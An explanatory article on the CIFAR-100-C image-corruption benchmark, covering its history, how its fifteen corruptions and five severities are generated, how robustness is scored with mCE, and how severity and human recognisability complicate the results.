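# CIFAR-100-C and the common-corruption benchmark: what it measures about predictions and explanations

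## What is CIFAR-100-C, and what kind of robustness does it test?

CIFAR-100-C is a collection of small, deliberately degraded photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "streetcar" or "otter". Developers train it on one set of labelled pictures, the training set, and then measure its performance on a separate set, the test set. The usual measure is top-1 error, the share of test pictures for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is wrong.

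The photographs come from CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of colour images, each only 32 by 32 pixels. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 100 classes, with 100 test images per class. Some of the classes are similar. For example, maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees each have their own class, and so do man, woman, boy, girl and baby.

To make CIFAR-100-C, its creators took the 10,000 test images and applied corruptions to them. A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur or fog, that pays no regard to the model under test and should leave the object recognisable. The benchmark has fifteen types:

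- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption comes at five preset strengths, called severities, from 1 (mildest) to 5. A clean image is the original, before any corruption.

### Where the benchmark came from

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the design in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. At the time, most work on the robustness of vision models dealt with images that an attacker had deliberately altered. Researchers who studied ordinary degradation each picked their own distortions. One group used impulse noise to make Google's image-recognition service fail, another compared people and networks on Gaussian noise and blur, and a third used noise and elastic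 deformation. This made results hard to compare, and researchers could choose distortions that favored a new method. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed, public set of distortions to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking".

Their main dataset was ImageNet-C, which applies the fifteen corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a much larger dataset than CIFAR-100, with 1,000 classes. They also listed several smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C, which is built on a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, but they did not list CIFAR-100-C.

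CIFAR-100-C has its own record on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, a copy of the front page of Hendrycks's code repository, links to it and recommends the two CIFAR versions for "even quicker experimentation". CIFAR-100-C was most likely released in late 2019. The Zenodo record *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019) dates from 9 January 2019, and the CIFAR-100-C record has a much higher number, so it is presumably later. The code for *AugMix*, a training method that Hendrycks and others developed, downloads CIFAR-100-C from that record, and the code repository dates from 5 December 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AugMix*.

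Results under the name "CIFAR-100-C" are slightly older than that. The first published ones appear to be in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2020), which reports work presented at a machine-learning workshop in 2019. Chun, Oh and colleagues made their own corrupted images by applying the 75 ImageNet-C transformations (fifteen types at five severities) to CIFAR-100. Their baseline, a large PyramidNet-200 network, had a top-1 error of 16.45% on clean images and 45.11% on corrupted ones.

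*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) seems to report the first results on the released files. Its four networks had errors between 53.3% and 59.3% with standard training. Comparing these errors with PyramidNet-200's can't show that the networks' size or type made them less robust, because the training and images also differed. The images differed because several corruptions have a random element (each fog cloud, for instance, is unique to its image). Because of this randomness, Hendrycks recommends in his repository using the ready-made files rather than generating the corruptions again, so that everyone tests on the same pixels.

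### What the files contain

In galilai-group's loading program, *Source code for stable_datasets.images.cifar100_c*, each corruption type is one file of 50,000 images, with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 followed by the same 10,000 at severity 2, and so on up to severity 5. Fifteen types give 750,000 images. CIFAR-100-C has no training portion.

The 750,000 images are 75 corrupted versions of each of 10,000 photographs, so the benchmark covers many conditions but no more objects than CIFAR-100 itself.

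The CIFAR-100-C download contains nineteen corruption types, but scores normally leave out four of them: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (mud or rain on the lens) and saturation. Hendrycks and Dietterich added these four, one for each category of corruption, so that researchers could tune their methods without using the test corruptions. The extra types cause some confusion about the count. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) counts nineteen types for the CIFAR sets but fifteen for ImageNet-C, plus four for validation, although the four extra types are the same in both cases.

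Researchers also differ in how much of the set they use. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) averages its corruption results over all fifteen types and all five severities, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5. Both practices are common, so an "error on CIFAR-100-C" can be an average over all 75 conditions or over only the 15 at severity 5. The second average is usually much higher.

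The benchmark takes little compute to run because its images are small, but this limits what it can show. In an early draft of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) warned that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. A good score on CIFAR-100-C is therefore weak evidence that a model for full-size photographs will be robust to corruption.

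### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as the training data. The classifier is $f$, and $c$ is a corruption from a set $C$. The probability is the chance that $f$ labels an image correctly after corruption $c$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that probability over corruptions.

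The usual corruption accuracy gives all 75 conditions equal weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich's own summary score, the mean corruption error, also compares the model with a reference network. In principle, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody knows those frequencies, and they depend on the camera and the place. A traffic camera in Norway, for example, records a lot of snow and very little zoom blur. Equal weighting is therefore a convention, and a user with a particular setting in mind may do better to look at the corruptions that occur there.

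Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich give the common formulation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for a small change to the pixel values, and $b$ limits its size. The attacker looks for the change within that limit that most reduces this classifier's accuracy. The formula uses one $\delta$ for all images, but in practice an attack computes a new one for each. The change may be invisible to a person, whereas a corruption such as heavy fog is easy to see and does not depend on the model being tested.

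Corruption accuracy is an average over corruption types, so it can hide a severe failure on one of them. A model that is right on 90% of images under fourteen corruption types and on 10% under the fifteenth still has a corruption accuracy of about 85%. A high average also gives no protection against an attacker, who needs only one change that makes the model fail.

The experiments of Chun and colleagues show how far the two kinds of robustness can come apart. Their attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which works out for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker increases the model's error, and then shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. They compared standard training with two alternatives. One adds Gaussian noise to the training images. The other, adversarial logit pairing, trains the network on attacked images and pushes its outputs for the clean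 and the attacked version of an image towards each other. The figures are top-1 errors on CIFAR-100, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | FGSM attack | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.45 | 84.20 | 45.11 | 74.62 | 46.77 | 30.66 | 38.65 |
| With Gaussian noise | 19.49 | 85.08 | 42.01 | 54.63 | 48.42 | 31.54 | 38.48 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 24.75 | 51.32 | 50.04 | 69.94 | 51.75 | 40.62 | 44.70 |

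Adversarial logit pairing cut the error under attack by a third or more but raised the error on corrupted images by about five points, so the standard network was the better choice for labeling blurred or snowy pictures. The error on corrupted images rose partly because the network also became worse at clean images. The gap between its clean and corrupted error was slightly smaller than the baseline's. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training had almost no effect on CIFAR-100-C error, which averaged 55.2% across their four networks, against 55.6% for standard training.

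It makes sense, then, to report both. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* treats clean, adversarial and corrupted images as three complementary tests of the same model.

Corruption robustness also differs from prediction stability, which is how often a model predicts the same class for the clean and corrupted versions of an image, whether or not that class is correct. If a model labels a photograph of a seal "otter" both with and without added fog, its prediction is stable but wrong.

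### The rule against training on the test corruptions

A researcher could easily get a good score on CIFAR-100-C by adding the same fifteen corruptions to the training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich prohibited this in their 2018 draft. In the 2019 paper, they discourage it and ask anyone who does it to say so clearly. They allow other training data, cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise.

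Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know how a model handles corruptions that are new to it, because people handle them well (a new Instagram filter gives them no trouble) and because no list of fifteen can cover every corruption a camera will encounter. Testing a network on corruptions it was trained on does not measure this. Earlier experiments had already shown that the benefit of such training can be narrow. For example, networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not become robust to other blurs.

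In the table above, adding Gaussian noise, one of the fifteen test corruptions, during training lowered the error on the noise category by 20 points. The error rose slightly on blur and weather and hardly changed on the digital category. The overall average still improved by three points, and a reader who saw only that number could mistake it for a general gain in robustness. Training on all fifteen corruptions would improve the average far more and make it even less informative about general robustness.

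AugMix trains a network on mixtures of altered images. To follow the benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues excluded contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations, which might overlap with those corruptions. They also used no noise or blur. The average error of their four networks on CIFAR-100-C still fell from 55.6% to 38.3%, and this improvement cannot come from training directly on the test corruptions.

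Test-time adaptation is a harder case because it adjusts a model during the test, using the corrupted images but not their labels. This may be sensible in a deployed system, but the model has had some exposure to the corruption, so its score is not comparable with that of a network that stays fixed.

### Explanations as well as answers

Everything above concerns the predicted label. Many users also want an explanation, meaning an account of what the prediction was based on, and two kinds of explanation are relevant here.

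A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it mattered to the prediction. If a classifier labels a photograph "streetcar", the map might give high scores to the row of windows and the pole on the roof, and low scores to the sky. Researchers usually draw the map as a heat map over the picture. Of the many methods for computing one, some measure how much the classifier's score for "streetcar" changes when each pixel is changed slightly, while others cover up parts of the image and record how far that score drops.

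A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores concepts a person can understand, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Given a photograph of a seal, it might score "flippers" and "whiskers" high and "shell" low, and so predict "seal". The active concepts serve as the explanation. If the model misses the flippers, a user can correct that score and have the model recompute the class. Editing a saliency map wouldn't change the prediction, because the map is normally computed for a finished classifier and plays no part in the prediction.

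Even when a corruption leaves a classifier's answer unchanged, a change in the explanation can matter. Suppose a biologist uses a classifier to sort pictures from a trail camera. On a clear day it returns "beaver", and the saliency map marks the flat tail. In fog it returns "beaver" again, but the map marks the pond. Both answers are correct, so the corruption accuracy is unaffected. But if the map is accurate, the second answer was little more than a guess from the surroundings, and an otter in the same pond might well get the same label. The biologist would want to know this before relying on the foggy pictures. Concept bottleneck models have a similar practical problem. If fog scrambles the concept scores, the person who checks and corrects them is working from bad information, even when the final label is right.

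A changed explanation can be correct. If the fog hides the tail completely, the classifier has to use something else, and an accurate map should show that.

Hendrycks and Dietterich mention explanations only briefly, noting that when small changes to an image easily alter a model's output, those changes could also destabilise methods that explain a decision by adjusting an image step by step. Their benchmark does not score explanations, and CIFAR-100-C has class labels but no concept labels and no record of which pixels should matter. However, every file keeps the test images in the same order, so a researcher can compare the explanation for a clean image with the explanations for each of its 75 corrupted versions.

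## How are the fifteen corruptions made, and what do the five severities mean?

A short program makes each corrupted image in the benchmark by changing the pixel values of a clean photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich use one program for each corruption type. Each program has one or more adjustable settings, and each of the five severities is a preset for those settings. The meaning of "fog, severity 3" therefore depends on the preset in the fog program.

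A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but most of the programs use a scale from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (full brightness). When a change pushes a value below 0 or above 1, the program clips it, which means setting it to the nearer limit.

The settings for CIFAR images differ from those for ImageNet-C, and the two are easy to confuse because papers often quote only the ImageNet-C values. The CIFAR settings given here come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of Hendrycks's code that has separate values for images up to 32 pixels wide. Its Gaussian noise values agree with the range that *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) reports for the released CIFAR-10-C files. CIFAR-100-C presumably uses the same settings as CIFAR-10-C. YAMLE's motion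 blur is a rewrite, so it may differ from the original in detail.

### Noise

The three noise corruptions change each of an image's 3,072 values separately. Gaussian noise imitates the grain of a photograph taken in low light. Shot noise imitates the random variation in how many photons, or particles of light, a sensor counts. Impulse noise imitates errors in the stored bits, which set scattered values to their maximum or minimum.

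Cohen and Gilmore give the formulas. With $x$ for the clean value, $\tilde{x}$ for the corrupted one and $c$ for the severity setting, they are:

$$\text{Gaussian:}\quad \tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(x+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,c^2)$$

$$\text{Shot:}\quad \tilde{x}=\mathrm{clip}(k/c),\qquad k\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)$$

$$\text{Impulse:}\quad \tilde{x}=\begin{cases}x & \text{(chance } 1-c)\\ 0 & \text{(chance } c/2)\\ 1 & \text{(chance } c/2)\end{cases}$$

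In the Gaussian formula, $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $c$, so about two thirds of the draws lie between $-c$ and $+c$. In the shot formula, $k$ is a photon count drawn from a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, with average $c\,x$. A lower $c$ means fewer photons and a noisier picture. In the impulse formula, $c$ is the share of values that the program replaces.

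This example applies each noise at severity 5 for CIFAR images to a brown pixel with red at 0.6, green at 0.4 and blue at 0.2.

Gaussian noise has $c=0.10$ at that severity. If the three draws are +0.05, −0.12 and +0.03, the pixel becomes 0.65, 0.28 and 0.23, a redder brown.

Shot noise has $c=50$, so the average photon counts for this pixel are 30, 20 and 10. Suppose the actual counts are 34, 17 and 11. Dividing by 50 gives 0.68, 0.34 and 0.22. The standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{x/c}$, which is about 0.11 for the red value and 0.06 for the blue one, so brighter values receive more noise. A black pixel receives none, as Cohen and Gilmore point out, because its average count is zero. Gaussian noise also speckles the dark parts of a picture.

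Impulse noise has $c=0.07$, so each value has a 3.5% chance of becoming 0, a 3.5% chance of becoming 1 and a 93% chance of staying the same. If only the green value becomes 1, the pixel becomes 0.6, 1 and 0.2, a bright yellow-green dot on a brown surface. All three values of a pixel stay the same about 80% of the time ($0.93^3$), so roughly one pixel in five changes colour.

Gaussian and shot noise change almost every pixel value, but the errors partly cancel when averaged over an area, so large uniform surfaces survive better than thin lines. Impulse noise completely destroys a few values and leaves the rest unchanged, so a filter that replaces each value with the median of its neighbours would remove most of the noise.

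### Blur

Most blurs replace each pixel by a weighted average of the pixels around it. Mathematically this is a convolution of the image with a kernel, which is a small grid of weights:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,j}=\sum_{u,v}k_{u,v}\,x_{i-u,\,j-v},\qquad \sum_{u,v}k_{u,v}=1$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$, and $k_{u,v}$ is the weight of the pixel $u$ rows and $v$ columns away. The weights add up to 1, so the picture's overall brightness stays the same. If the kernel is a 3-by-3 square of equal weights, a white line one pixel wide on a black background becomes a band three pixels wide and a third as bright. Two thin lines next to each other merge into one band. Blur therefore destroys fine detail but keeps large shapes.

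Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus picture. Its kernel is a disk because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disk. For 32-pixel images, the disk's radius is half a pixel or less at severities 1 to 3, so it covers only the central pixel, and all the blur comes from a slight smoothing the program applies to the kernel. The central pixel has about 85%, 62% and 45% of the weight at severities 1, 2 and 3. At severity 4 the disk covers five pixels in a plus shape, and the central pixel's share falls to 20%. At severity 5 it covers a 3-by-3 square, and the share is 11%.

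Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. The program blurs the image slightly, moves pixels at random to positions no more than one pixel away, and blurs the result again. Because the shuffling is random, glass blur isn't a true convolution. The shuffling breaks up edges but leaves the pixels' colours nearly unchanged.

Motion blur imitates a moving camera. The kernel is a line at a random angle, and in YAMLE's version its weights are largest in the middle. Detail along the direction of movement disappears, but a line running in that direction stays fairly sharp.

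Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. The program enlarges the image in small steps, crops each copy back to 32 by 32 pixels and averages the copies with the original. The centre barely moves from copy to copy, so an object there stays sharper than one near the edge, which smears outwards. At severity 5 the largest enlargement is about 25%, which shifts things at the border by about four pixels.

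### Weather

Snow is the most elaborate of the fifteen corruptions. The program fills a layer with random values, enlarges the pattern at most severities, keeps only the brightest spots and smears them downward to make falling flakes. It then fades the colours of the whole photograph by mixing in a pale grey version. Finally, it adds the flakes twice, once as they are and once turned upside down, and the bright ones erase the original values beneath them.

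Frost imitates ice crystals on a lens or window. The program picks one of five pictures of frost, cuts out a random piece and adds it to the photograph. At severity 5, it adds 45% of the frost's brightness to 75% of the photograph's. The frost hides some of the object and adds edges and textures that were not in the scene. Where the sum exceeds full brightness, the program clips it, which removes the photograph's detail there.

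Fog adds a smooth random cloud. The program makes it with the diamond-square algorithm, a method from computer graphics for drawing landscapes and clouds. It starts with a few widely spaced points, fills in the points between them with the average of their neighbours plus a random amount, and repeats this on an ever finer grid with ever smaller random amounts. If $h$ is the thickness of the resulting cloud at a pixel, from 0 to 1, and $m$ is the brightest value in the photograph, then:

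$$\tilde{x}=\frac{m}{m+c}\,(x+c\,h)$$

The fraction in front keeps the picture from becoming too bright, but it also reduces the photograph's own contrast. If the photograph contains some pure white ($m=1$), that contrast falls to 83% of its original value at severity 1 ($c=0.2$) and to 40% at severity 5 ($c=1.5$). Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the program has no distance information, so its fog can be thickest over the nearest object.

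Brightness imitates stronger daylight. The program describes each pixel by its hue, its saturation (how strong the colour is) and its value (the largest of the red, green and blue numbers), then adds a constant to the value only. This loses significant detail only in bright areas. At severity 5 the constant is 0.3, so every pixel whose value was above 0.7 ends up at the maximum, and the detail in a bright sky or on a white bird may vanish.

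### Digital distortions

Contrast in real photographs varies with the lighting and the colour of the object, but the benchmark only lowers it. The program moves every value in a colour channel towards that channel's average over the whole image. At severity 5 each value keeps 15% of its distance from the average, so a channel that used all 256 levels now uses about 38, and rounding merges similar levels. A person sees a nearly uniform grey-brown patch, although a program could undo much of the damage by stretching the values.

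The elastic distortion stretches and contracts small regions of the image. One part of it moves three reference points by random amounts and stretches or skews the whole image to fit. The other shifts each pixel by a small random amount, smoothing the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together. The distortion mainly alters shape and position, and hardly changes colours.

Pixelation happens when someone enlarges a low-resolution image. The program shrinks the picture and scales it back up to 32 by 32 pixels. At severity 1 it shrinks the picture to 30 by 30, which is hard to notice. At severity 5 it shrinks the picture to 20 by 20, so the final image is made from 400 pixels instead of 1,024.

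The JPEG compression corruption saves the image as a low-quality JPEG file and loads it again. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine patterns most. At low quality, the blocks become visible and small details inside them blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every ImageNet-C image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so the whole dataset has a little of this compression. The CIFAR files avoid it because they store plain arrays of pixel values.

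The four extra corruptions, meant for tuning a method, are made in similar ways. Speckle noise adds random noise in proportion to each pixel's brightness. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels with weights that fall off along a bell curve. Spatter draws drops over parts of the picture, and saturate makes the colours weaker or stronger.

### The settings

The table gives the settings in YAMLE's code for severities 1 to 5. For corruptions with more than one setting, it shows the most informative one or two.

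| Corruption | Setting | CIFAR images | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Shot noise | average photon count at full brightness | 500, 250, 100, 75, 50 | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| Impulse noise | share of values replaced (%) | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 3, 6, 9, 17, 27 |
| Defocus blur | radius of the disk (pixels) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
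| Glass blur | blur width (pixels) / rounds of shuffling | 0.05/1, 0.25/1, 0.4/1, 0.25/2, 0.4/2 | 0.7/2, 0.9/1, 1/3, 1.1/2, 1.5/2 |
| Motion blur | width of the smear (pixels) | 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 | 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 |
| Zoom blur | upper limit of enlargement (%) | 6, 11, 16, 21, 26 | 11, 16, 21, 26, 31 |
| Snow | weight of the original colours | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.55 |
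| Frost | weight of photograph + frost (%) | 100+20, 100+30, 90+40, 85+40, 75+45 | 100+40, 80+60, 70+70, 65+70, 60+75 |
| Fog | strength of the cloud | 0.2, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Contrast | share of contrast kept | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Elastic | local shift before smoothing (share of image width) | 0, 0.05, 0.08, 0.1, 0.1 | 2, 2, 0.05, 0.07, 0.12 |
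| Pixelation | resolution kept (%) | 95, 90, 85, 75, 65 | 60, 50, 40, 30, 25 |
| JPEG | quality setting | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

The CIFAR settings are much milder than those of ImageNet-C. Cohen and Gilmore note that the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C lies between severities 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, so they tested their CIFAR-10 networks on their own scale, which includes stronger noise. For JPEG compression and pixelation, severity 5 in the CIFAR sets is milder than severity 1 in ImageNet-C. Chun and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C transformations to CIFAR-100 themselves. If they kept the ImageNet settings, their strongest Gaussian noise was almost four times as strong as in the released CIFAR-100-C files, which would help explain why their standard network did so badly under noise.

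Milder settings don't make the small images easier, however, because they have fewer pixels to average over. A patch a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as the picture has 8 by 8 pixels in a CIFAR image and 56 by 56 in an ImageNet photograph at the common size of 224 by 224. Averaging over $n$ pixels divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so severity 5 Gaussian noise leaves an error of about 0.10/8 = 0.0125 in the patch's average colour on CIFAR and about 0.38/56 = 0.007 on ImageNet. By this measure the small image is noisier, although its setting is about a quarter as large. The calculation covers only coarse features such as the colour of a patch, but it shows that one can't rank the two benchmarks by comparing their settings.

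### Steps of unequal size

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose each corruption's scale to run from weak to strong. For ImageNet-C, they describe the range as "negligible to pulverizing". The design doesn't guarantee equal steps, and some steps in the CIFAR settings are very unequal.

Motion blur is practically the same corruption at severities 3 and 4. Both use a smear of width 2, and the only difference is that the kernel can extend eight pixels from the centre at severity 4 instead of six. In YAMLE's version, the extra pixels carry about 0.1% of the weight. Glass blur is also nearly the same at severities 1 and 2, because the shuffling is identical and blur widths of 0.05 and 0.25 pixels both leave a pixel almost unchanged. At severity 4, glass blur blurs less than at severity 3 but shuffles the pixels twice.

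The elastic distortion may not get stronger at every step. Severity 1 has no local shifts and only stretches and skews the whole image, moving its reference points by up to 2.6 pixels. That limit shrinks with every severity, to about 1 pixel at severity 5, while the local shifts grow. At severity 2 the local shifts are still negligible, typically about 0.04 pixels after smoothing, so severity 2 may well distort the image less than severity 1. At severity 5 they are typically about half a pixel.

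Two of the extra types have a different effect at higher severities. Saturate removes most of the colour from the image at severities 1 and 2 and makes the colours stronger from severity 3 on. Spatter adds water up to severity 3 and mud at severities 4 and 5.

A graph of accuracy against severity is therefore hard to interpret. If a model's accuracy barely falls between two levels, the model may be robust to the stronger corruption, or the second level may be hardly stronger than the first. A sudden drop under defocus blur between severities 3 and 4 may occur only because the blur disk grows beyond one pixel there. The graph is still useful for comparing two models at the same level, since both are tested on the same images.

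### Equal severities, unequal damage

The severity levels of fog and Gaussian noise have no common unit. At severity 3 on the CIFAR scale, Gaussian noise changes a pixel value by about 0.06 on average, while fog of medium thickness ($h=0.5$) raises a dark value of 0.1 to about 0.27. That change is nearly three times as large, though the same fog hardly affects a value near 0.5.

A larger change in pixel values doesn't necessarily cause more errors. Fog varies slowly across the picture, so it shifts neighbouring pixels by similar amounts and leaves edges fainter but in the same place. Noise changes each pixel independently and can hide a faint edge completely. Chun and colleagues' standard network made more than twice as many errors under noise as under the weather corruptions.

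Even closely related corruptions can reduce accuracy by different amounts. Cohen and Gilmore tested an ordinary wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on the official CIFAR-10-C files. It classified 91.0% of clean images correctly. Averaged over the five severities, its accuracy was 68.8% under Gaussian noise, 74.5% under shot noise and 76.3% under impulse noise. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) found that on ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise visibly hurt the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, from severity 3, while shot noise did so only from severity 4. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than brightness does, and they use a reference network in their mean corruption error to correct for such differences.

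The damage also depends on the photograph. Adding 0.3 to the brightness of a bright picture removes detail, while the same addition may make a dark picture easier to read. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes measuring the visible change in each image instead of relying on the program's settings. It uses visual information fidelity, a score that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered version. The paper's scale runs from 0, for no visible change, to 1, for the loss of all visual information.

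They then checked how much of that scale the five severities of ImageNet-C cover. Brightness covered the most, at 59% of the range. Gaussian noise covered 44%, nearly all of it in the upper half, so ImageNet-C hardly tests light noise. Motion blur and glass blur each covered 33%. These gaps can change which model looks better. Under Gaussian noise, one network was more accurate than a closely related one on the ImageNet-C images but less accurate when Shen and colleagues averaged over the whole range of visible change. The CIFAR settings would give different percentages, but they are also five fixed points on each scale.

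### Can anyone still recognise the object?

A corruption should leave the object recognisable. If it doesn't, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the classifier, because no classifier could do better than guess. The benchmark assumes that its corruptions meet this condition. In the *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* record, one label file applies to all the image files, so a corrupted picture keeps the label of the clean one.

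Zaigrajew and colleagues decided that the condition fails at the strongest level of ImageNet-C. They were studying how to remove a concept, such as "this picture is noisy", from a model's internal representation of an image. They left out severity 5 because it "often obscures the target object" and makes classification impractical. They based this judgement on looking at examples and didn't test it on people. Gaussian noise at this severity has a standard deviation of 0.38, more than a third of the distance from black to white, which helps explain their judgement.

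Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 participants online and tested them on fourteen corruptions, nine of them from ImageNet-C. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then picked one of 16 broad categories. The team collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on clean ones. For every corruption, accuracy fell slowly at first as the visible change increased, then much faster beyond a turning point that differed between corruptions. Under uniform noise, which is similar to Gaussian noise, the turning point came at about 0.8 on their scale, so people kept recognising objects until most of the visual information had gone.

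One can work out average human accuracy from the scores Shen and colleagues published for their networks. Over the full range from no visible change to total loss, people were right on about 82% of pictures under glass blur and 81% under frost. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, reached 47% and 43%. The networks answered with one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which Shen and colleagues then translated into the 16 categories. Much of what networks get wrong under these two corruptions is therefore still recognisable to people. Under very heavy Gaussian noise, above 0.85 on the scale, the most robust of the networks in the study did slightly better than people, so a picture that people can't make out may still contain usable information.

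None of these figures applies directly to CIFAR-100-C, and nobody appears to have run a similar test on it. The participants saw ordinary ImageNet photographs, which have far more pixels than the 1,024 in a CIFAR-100-C image. They also had an easier choice, because telling a dog from a car takes much less detail than telling a maple from an oak.

Whether a person can still recognise a corrupted CIFAR-100-C image probably depends on the class as much as on the corruption. A streetcar that is recognisable at 32 by 32 pixels is likely to remain so at 20 by 20, or under noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. But the five kinds of tree differ at this size in a little texture and the outline of the crown, which strong blur or pixelation removes. These corruptions also remove the small details that distinguish boy from girl and otter from seal, and some of these pairs are already hard to tell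 apart in the clean images.

Some images at severity 5 are probably unrecognisable, which would put the best possible accuracy below 100% by an unknown amount that varies between corruptions. Two models can still be compared on the same images, because the unrecognisable ones count against both. It is riskier to treat all of the error at severity 5 as a lack of robustness, or to say how far a model falls short of human vision, until someone has tested how well people recognise these small images.

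## How are results turned into a robustness score?

A full test on CIFAR-100-C or ImageNet-C gives 75 error rates, one for each corruption type at each severity, plus the error on clean images. Researchers combine these numbers in several ways, and the choice can change which of two models looks more robust.

### Corruption error and mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich score each corruption type against AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is:

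$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^{f}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the corruption errors over the fifteen corruption types. Papers usually give both as percentages, and lower is better. A corruption error of 80% means the model makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet on that corruption. Scores can exceed 100%. SqueezeNet, a very compact network, has an mCE of 104.4%.

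Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. On ImageNet-C, AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of images with altered brightness and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. A model that lowers its brightness error by one percentage point therefore lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points, while the same improvement under impulse noise lowers it by only 1.1. As a result, mCE gives more weight to the corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors.

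Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do". Any baseline puts the scores on a common scale, but the choice of baseline can change which of two similar models ranks higher. Suppose one model has 30% error under brightness and 80% under impulse noise, and another has 36% and 72%. The second has the lower plain average (54% against 55%), but after division by AlexNet's errors the first has the lower score (69.9% against 70.9%). The plain average is the mCE for a baseline that is always wrong, since every denominator is then 100%.

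The table gives AlexNet's average error on each corruption type and ResNet-50's published scores. The last column is the relative corruption error, which compares rises in error instead of total errors. All figures are percentages.

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's corruption error | ResNet-50's relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
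| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

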